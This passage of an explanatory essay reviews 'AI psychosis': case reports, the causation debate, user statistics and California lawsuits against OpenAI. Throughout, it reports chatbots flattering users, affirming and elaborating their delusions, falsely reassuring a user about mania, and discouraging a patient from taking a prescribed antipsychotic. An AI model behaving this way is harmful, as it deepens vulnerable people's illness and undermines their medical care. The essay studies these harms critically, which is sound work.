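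Augustin and colleagues call their version an "amplification spiral" and attribute it to three features of chatbots: linguistic alignment, the tendency to copy a user's wording and sentence structure; hyperpersonalized generation, which means producing new material from the user's history and ideas; and sycophancy. They illustrate the difference between the last two with a man who asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. "Great eye," it replied, which was flattery. It then listed supposed references to his mother, his former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol, which gave him new material for the delusion and did more damage than agreement alone would have.

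Some psychiatrists compare the result to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion to another. Augustin and colleagues accept the comparison only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. They describe their spiral as a hypothesis. Researchers have found evidence for each of the three features separately but have not yet shown that together they produce delusions. The spiral also does not explain why most heavy users stay well.

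It is also unclear whether the content of a chatbot's replies matters more than the time people spend using it. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whom Hart interviewed, said that time "seems to be the single biggest factor". The expert in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) says that even when AI seems to be the catalyst, people have often been staying up all night and cutting themselves off from others. Any absorbing activity that kept a vulnerable person awake for days might be dangerous in the same way. The plaintiffs' complaint about sycophancy depends on what ChatGPT said, while their complaint that OpenAI built it to hold attention could succeed based only on how long people used it.

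### When drugs came first

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a case in which drugs, rather than the chatbot, were the most likely cause. A man in his 30s with no psychiatric history went to a London emergency department after about a week of euphoria and disinhibition. He had slept roughly five hours in total over six nights. His symptoms had begun after an event where he took a large amount of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, along with ketamine, cocaine and alcohol. He believed that his brain was now perfect and that scientists should study its link with AI.

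He later gave the doctors a transcript of a long conversation with GPT-4o that began after he took the drugs. ChatGPT offered some sound advice, such as sleeping properly and not leaving his job without a plan. But when he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, it said, "You're not crazy… you might be a prototype for what's next." When he asked about mania, it told him that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in". ChatGPT had reassured Brooks in much the same way, treating the sensible doubt behind his request for peer review as a sign that he was not deluded.

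ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, an antipsychotic that the emergency doctors had prescribed. He declined it and said the chatbot's advice had influenced him. The doctors detained him under the Mental Health Act, and he agreed to take the drug once he was on the ward. His care plan included the instruction "no ChatGPT". His psychotic symptoms receded over the following weeks and did not return after he stopped the olanzapine during a later voluntary stay.

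Shah and Morrin consider the drugs the more likely cause and call any contribution from the chatbot speculative. The transcript is better evidence of a different harm. A chatbot that talks a patient out of medication can prolong an illness or make it more dangerous, whatever started it. The patient's account is close to Shah and Morrin's: "Psychosis made me vulnerable, and technology amplified that vulnerability." He also reported that another language model, given the same prompt, suggested he speak to a doctor.

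### Illness before heavy use

Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that an existing vulnerability leads a person to use a chatbot intensively, which then makes the condition worse. Someone entering a manic episode may be awake and full of ideas at four in the morning, when a chatbot will still answer. Someone who has begun to feel watched may want to ask about it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that people in a first episode of psychosis often ask search engines about their delusional perceptions early on. They can now ask a chatbot the same questions, and unlike a list of search results, it may agree with them.

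In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a case in which the direction of causation is unclear. A 13-year-old girl came to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, total insomnia, bizarre behaviour and fluctuating confusion. She had a racing heart and a slight fever. She heard the voices of ancestors and politicians and believed that others could hear her thoughts. Fever and fluctuating confusion can point to an infection or another physical illness affecting the brain, so doctors admitted her to a children's ward for extensive tests, which found no physical cause.

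Her parents had taken her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot over the previous three months. It had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and its answers about past lives suggested she had supernatural powers. She later recalled talking to it for five hours at night, "like a replacement friend". Her manic symptoms cleared over three weeks of treatment. She became depressed about two months after she first came to hospital, and her final diagnosis was bipolar affective disorder.

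Bipolar disorder can explain the girl's mania and depression without a chatbot. She also had a family history of mood disorder and earlier depressive symptoms, had probably caught a virus, and was drinking highly caffeinated energy drinks. Aquilina nevertheless thinks that unregulated access to chatbots can help bring on or prolong serious illness when combined with other risks. The nights of chatting may have deprived her of the sleep that kept her well, or may have been the first sign that she was becoming ill.

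Ms. A, this girl, and Shah and Morrin's patient all had signs of mania and had lost a great deal of sleep. Sleeplessness can set off mania and is also one of its symptoms, so the number of hours someone spent with a chatbot is weak evidence of which came first. Augustin and colleagues suggest that chat transcripts can document how a belief developed, and a clinician could better establish the order of events by comparing the transcripts' dates with what relatives remember about sleep and mood. The girl's later depression also shows why doctors need to follow these patients for months.

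### The dispute over the name

James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Hart that "psychosis" may be the wrong word for cases that involve "predominantly delusions". Morrin's group referred to psychosis in the title of its preprint but changed this to "artificial intelligence-associated delusions" in the journal version. Girgis uses a broader definition, under which a delusion alone counts as psychosis, so part of the disagreement is about how psychiatrists use the word.

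The evidence also depends on where the cases come from. Olisaeloka and colleagues agree that reports mention delusions far more often than hallucinations or disordered thought. But Aquilina's patient heard voices, and Ms. A was disorganised when she arrived at hospital. Patients who need a hospital are likely to be more seriously ill than people who describe their experience to a reporter, and "psychosis" is a reasonable label for many of these patients.

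A more serious objection is that the name implies a cause. A diagnosis of "substance-induced" mania includes the cause, and Shah and Morrin defended that attribution by citing the timing of the drug use and the patient's recovery while abstinent. "AI psychosis" sounds like the same kind of diagnosis, but there is no agreement on what evidence it would require. Olisaeloka and colleagues define it as covering both "AI-induced" and "AI-associated" psychosis, although only the first term implies that AI caused the illness. They keep the popular name as a provisional label because clinicians, researchers and the public already use it, and Hudon and Stip use it as a description without proposing a new disorder. That is reasonable among specialists, but a jury or a worried parent may not know that the label is meant to be provisional or only descriptive.

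The name may also be misleading because a delusion can be about AI without being caused by it. People have long had delusions about radio, television and satellites, which are not thought to cause psychosis. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that some AI-associated delusions might merely reflect how common chatbots have become, and that the media coverage could be a moral panic. Thomas Pollak of King's College London told Hart that some people in the field dismiss the whole idea as scaremongering. The comparison with older technology is limited, however, because chatbots can tell users that they are right.

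### How far doctors agree

Landymore's *Doctors Say AI Use Is Almost Certainly Linked to Developing Psychosis* reports that The Wall Street Journal found growing agreement among psychiatrists that chatbot use and psychosis are connected. Those it asked included leading psychiatrists who had reviewed the files of dozens of patients with prolonged, delusional chatbot conversations. The doctors expected long conversations to prove a risk factor but were wary of saying that chatbots cause the illness, so their agreement is narrower than the headline suggests. Landymore doesn't say how many doctors agreed, so it is unclear from the article how widely psychiatrists in general share the view.

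Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, appears to have moved towards this more cautious position. In August 2025 he wrote on social media that he had seen a dozen people enter hospital after "losing touch with reality because of AI" (Harrison Dupré, *Research Psychiatrist Warns He's Seeing a Wave of AI Psychosis*). He later told The Wall Street Journal that the technology "might not introduce the delusion" but accepts it as true and reflects it back, and so is "complicit". Pierre, who works at the same university, made the case for a larger role by asking the newspaper why a patient would "just happen to coincidentally" become psychotic while using a chatbot. One possible answer is that hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, so some would become psychotic during a period of heavy use even if the chatbots had no effect.

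## Where the sides part: can a chatbot cause this, and did it in these cases?

If some people would become psychotic during heavy chatbot use by coincidence, a collection of such cases cannot show that chatbots caused the psychosis. Lawyers distinguish general causation, whether a product can cause a given kind of harm, from specific causation, whether it caused a particular plaintiff's harm. Irwin, Madden and Brooks will probably need evidence of both.

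### Patient records and chat logs

Østergaard and two colleagues at Aarhus searched the notes of all 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings of each. Of more than 10 million notes, 181 matched, from 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the matching notes independently and agreed that 38 patients might have come to harm through a chatbot. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems. Delusions were the main problem for 11 patients.

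The eleven patients found among about 54,000 do not establish how common chatbot-related delusions are. The true number could be much higher, because clinicians had not routinely asked about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini. It could also be lower, because the criteria covered delusions about a chatbot as well as delusions that a chatbot had encouraged. The researchers warn that the notes are not evidence of a causal effect, since no one knows how these patients would have fared without a chatbot. They also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as for company or to learn about their condition.

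Everyone in the records was receiving psychiatric care, and the published categories do not separate people who were ill before they used a chatbot from those who fell ill afterwards. The study is therefore a weak test of the claim that ChatGPT can make a healthy person psychotic.

Chat logs could help establish the order of events because every message is dated. *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* (López González) describes a planned project at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford that would compare patients' logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists who reported Ms. A's case, does not rule out that heavy chatbot use is only a symptom of psychosis. He compares it to a patient taking a lot of showers when becoming manic, where the showers do not cause the mania.

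The project should show whether odd beliefs appeared in a patient's messages before the chatbot encouraged them. But its subjects are people with mental illness, and without logs from heavy users who stayed well, researchers could not tell whether the same flattering exchanges are just as common among those users.

Existing research has not proven even the more modest claim, that chatbots worsen psychosis. *The Parallel Consultation*, a 2026 review of how patients use language models, concludes that reports so far can suggest mechanisms but cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen the illness. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles and finds that emotionally dependent use is associated with symptoms of mental illness. This could mean chatbots harm people or that distressed people turn to chatbots.

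### What OpenAI's user figures can prove

To suggest the scale of the problem, the complaints use OpenAI's estimate of possible psychosis or mania, which comes to 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. A population that large would include many people with psychosis even without chatbots. In *International Incidence of Psychotic Disorders, 2002–17*, Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year, which would be about 213,000 new cases a year among 800 million people. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 300 has schizophrenia, which would be about 2.7 million people in a population of that size.

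The 560,000 and 213,000 figures measure different things, so the difference between them can't be attributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI counted users whose messages in a given week showed possible signs of illness, however long they had been ill, and may have included some who were writing fiction. Jongsma and colleagues estimated how many people become ill for the first time in a year. ChatGPT's users also aren't representative of the world's population. If they are younger than average, one would expect more first episodes among them, because psychosis often begins in early adulthood.

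ChatGPT could cause some first episodes even though the background rate is high. Suppose that 1% of its users, or 8 million people, use it very heavily, and that this doubles their risk. About 2,100 of them would have had a first episode each year anyway, and another 2,100 would have one because of ChatGPT. The total for all users would rise by only 1%, too little to notice. A study that compared heavy users with similar light users could detect the difference if it measured their use before symptoms began. Neither the Danish records nor OpenAI's estimate includes such a comparison.

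A doubling of risk also matters in civil court, where the usual standard of proof is "more likely than not." In this example, half the first episodes among heavy users would be due to ChatGPT, so there would be an even chance that it caused any given episode. If the risk more than doubled, the statistics alone would make ChatGPT more likely than not to be the cause.

### What California law requires

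Under the California Judicial Council's standard jury instructions, plaintiffs must prove that ChatGPT was a "substantial factor" in causing their illness, but not that it was the only cause or even the main one. A substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. Conduct generally does not qualify if the same harm would have happened without it.

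Two further instructions deal with people who were already vulnerable. A defendant must fully compensate an unusually susceptible plaintiff for the harm it caused, even if a healthier person would not have been hurt. A plaintiff with an existing condition can recover only to the extent that the defendant made it worse.

Most of the psychiatrists' positions are therefore compatible with a successful claim. If ChatGPT triggered psychosis in a predisposed user, OpenAI cannot escape liability by pointing to the predisposition. If ChatGPT amplified an existing illness, the user can still claim for the worsening, though probably for less money. Even Shah and Morrin, who mainly blamed drugs for their patient's psychosis, described the chatbot as one of several interacting factors in his behaviour, treatment and deterioration. A lawyer could build a case on that role even though a doctor might consider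 it minor. Some plaintiffs now openly rely on the amplifier view. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who says he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and it drove him deeper into them.

The plaintiffs will still need experts to testify that ChatGPT's role was medically probable, and a judge decides whether a jury may hear them. In *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), the California Supreme Court told trial judges to exclude expert opinion that is speculative, rests on unreliable material or does not follow from the material cited. Under that test, a judge could exclude testimony about aberrant salience if the expert relied only on the papers cited in the complaints. Testimony based on a plaintiff's dated chat logs and medical records would be harder to exclude.

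Since 2024, the law has also restricted the defence's experts. Once a plaintiff's expert has testified that a cause is medically probable, a defence expert may propose a different cause only if it is also medically probable. OpenAI's experts could still say that the plaintiff's theory falls short of that standard, but they could not simply list a breakup, autism and depression as possible causes.

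Early warnings matter to the separate question of whether OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. Fortune (2025) reports the suits' allegation that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. Østergaard's editorial of August 2023 also came before the release. But under the strict liability rule, a company must warn of risks that it knew about or that generally accepted scientific knowledge would have revealed, and a psychiatrist's hypothesis with invented examples hardly counts as generally accepted knowledge. The editorial may be more useful for the negligence claim, which depends on what a reasonable company should have known. For the weeks after 2 May 2025, OpenAI's own post of that date is better evidence than the editorial or the alleged internal warnings.

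### The three plaintiffs

Irwin has the clearest illness, but its cause is the most uncertain. According to his complaint from the Tech Justice Law Project, he sent 10 to 20 messages a day until March 2025 and an average of 730 a day on 21 and 22 May. His lawyers can present this as a rising dose followed by an injury. OpenAI could present it as the course of a manic episode, in which a person talks more and more to anyone who will answer. The complaint also says he "hadn't slept in days" by 18 and 19 May. The lost sleep is part of the harm ChatGPT did if its praise kept him awake, but if he was awake because he was already manic, the messages are a symptom, as the showers were for Sarma's patient.

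His autism, his breakup and the "deep depression" recorded in ChatGPT's saved memory are just as ambiguous. They could make him the susceptible plaintiff whom the law protects, or be signs that he was becoming ill anyway. His relapses while not using ChatGPT remain a problem for his lawyers, but even if he was going to develop bipolar disorder, he could argue that ChatGPT brought on the first episode sooner or prolonged it. After he left the Mayo Clinic, he said he could cause mass casualties if his "AI brother" gave the go-ahead. ChatGPT had plainly shaped his beliefs by then, but the content of a delusion doesn't prove what caused the illness.

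Brooks's case presents almost the opposite problem, because he gave up his belief after a reply from Gemini. A manic or psychotic illness does not usually end because of a second opinion, so an independent illness does not explain this well. The heavy cannabis use and late nights that The New York Times described may have made him more credulous, but they do not explain why he gave up the belief when he did. However, if his belief depended so closely on what ChatGPT told him, he may have been deceived rather than delusional.

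Brooks's claim could still succeed if he was never deluded. According to the complaint from the Tech Justice Law Project, he forgot to eat, withdrew from his family and grew increasingly paranoid. A person can suffer serious distress without a psychiatric disorder, and California does not require a diagnosis for every emotional distress claim. But tort law generally does not compensate people for purely financial losses from a defective product. His claim would be much weaker if a jury decided that he had lost only money and professional standing. That gives his lawyers a reason to prefer a medical label. OpenAI could also argue that he was partly at fault for continuing despite his doubts, though his more than 50 requests for a reality check are a good counterargument.

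Madden had no test of her beliefs like the one Brooks got from Gemini. Given her interest in new age religion, she could plausibly have explored such ideas without ChatGPT, and many people hold them without becoming ill. Her lawyers need to show when her interest became a conviction that her friends were not real, and whether ChatGPT had begun to speak as a divine being before then. Her financial losses are more directly linked to ChatGPT, which allegedly encouraged the decisions that led to them. That encouragement could have harmed her even if she was not psychotic. Her involuntary commitment does, however, give her stronger evidence of psychiatric injury than Brooks has.

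The lawyers' memorandum, which accompanies the Superior Court of California order, adds suicidal ideation to the list of harms Madden and Irwin suffered. It also lists wrongful death among their claims, although both are alive, so it is an unreliable guide to either case.

### OpenAI's defence

When the seven suits were filed, OpenAI called the situation "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings. It added that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm conversations down and direct people to real-world support. Irwin's mother had approached the company in July 2025 for help with the cost of his care. In the complaint, his lawyers say that the private negotiations lasted six weeks and that OpenAI was mainly interested in studying him to improve its models.

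The lawyers expect OpenAI to use the same defences in all the cases, so its November 2025 answer to Adam Raine's parents is the best available guide to them. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused their son's death. It said that he had shown risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the product. The argument about earlier risk would apply most easily to Irwin. It would be difficult to apply to Brooks unless his records show something his complaint omits. When Brooks raised his brother's worry about mania, ChatGPT told him the opposite of "seek help".

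OpenAI has also argued, in response to a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known the plans of the gunman, a ChatGPT user, and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence suits a crime against other people better than it suits the survivors' cases, where the person in danger was the user.

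Some lawyers object to treating a chatbot's words as a defective product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected product liability claims by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, because product liability law does not extend to the ideas in a book. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argued in a Florida case against the chatbot company Character.AI that the First Amendment protects what chatbots produce. In 2025, the Florida judge let product claims proceed only insofar as they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction is awkward for the survivors because sycophancy is a product of training, but Brooks encountered it only in what the chatbot wrote about mathematics.

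OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT may help both sides. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, the company published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. In October 2025 it said that clinicians had found 39% fewer undesirable replies from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. California does not let plaintiffs use evidence of later safety measures to prove negligence, but its supreme court allowed such evidence in strict liability cases in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974).

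Independent tests support this. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) reports that researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London tested five chatbots with simulated psychosis scenarios. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini often reinforced the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude responded more safely. A safer chatbot was therefore possible by 2026, but the plaintiffs would want to show that OpenAI could have built one by the spring of 2025. Gemini's poor result is surprising, given its blunt answer to Brooks. It may have answered him that way because he came to it with a fresh question, without the weeks of conversation he had had with ChatGPT.

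### The coordinated proceeding

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California ordered that twelve cases be coordinated, including all three survivor suits, and recommended San Francisco as the site. OpenAI supported the request. The order paused the cases and barred challenges to the complaints until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that the Judicial Council then created the joint proceeding, JCCP No. 5431. Coordination lets one judge manage the shared evidence, but it does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective or harmed anyone.

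The proceeding has since grown. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* put the number of suits at 19. At a hearing on 24 July, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, and the judge began to plan litigation that could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In federal court, Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause a related suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled on the overlap with the state cases, not on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

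In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits it expected to join the proceeding. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say they suffered "AI-induced psychosis", a stronger causal label than the "AI-related delusional disorder" in the survivors' complaints. Hill had wanted to communicate with a dead loved one, as Ms. A had. The same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated actions. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) compares these actions to the states' recently settled claims against Meta. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families in the San Francisco litigation as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.
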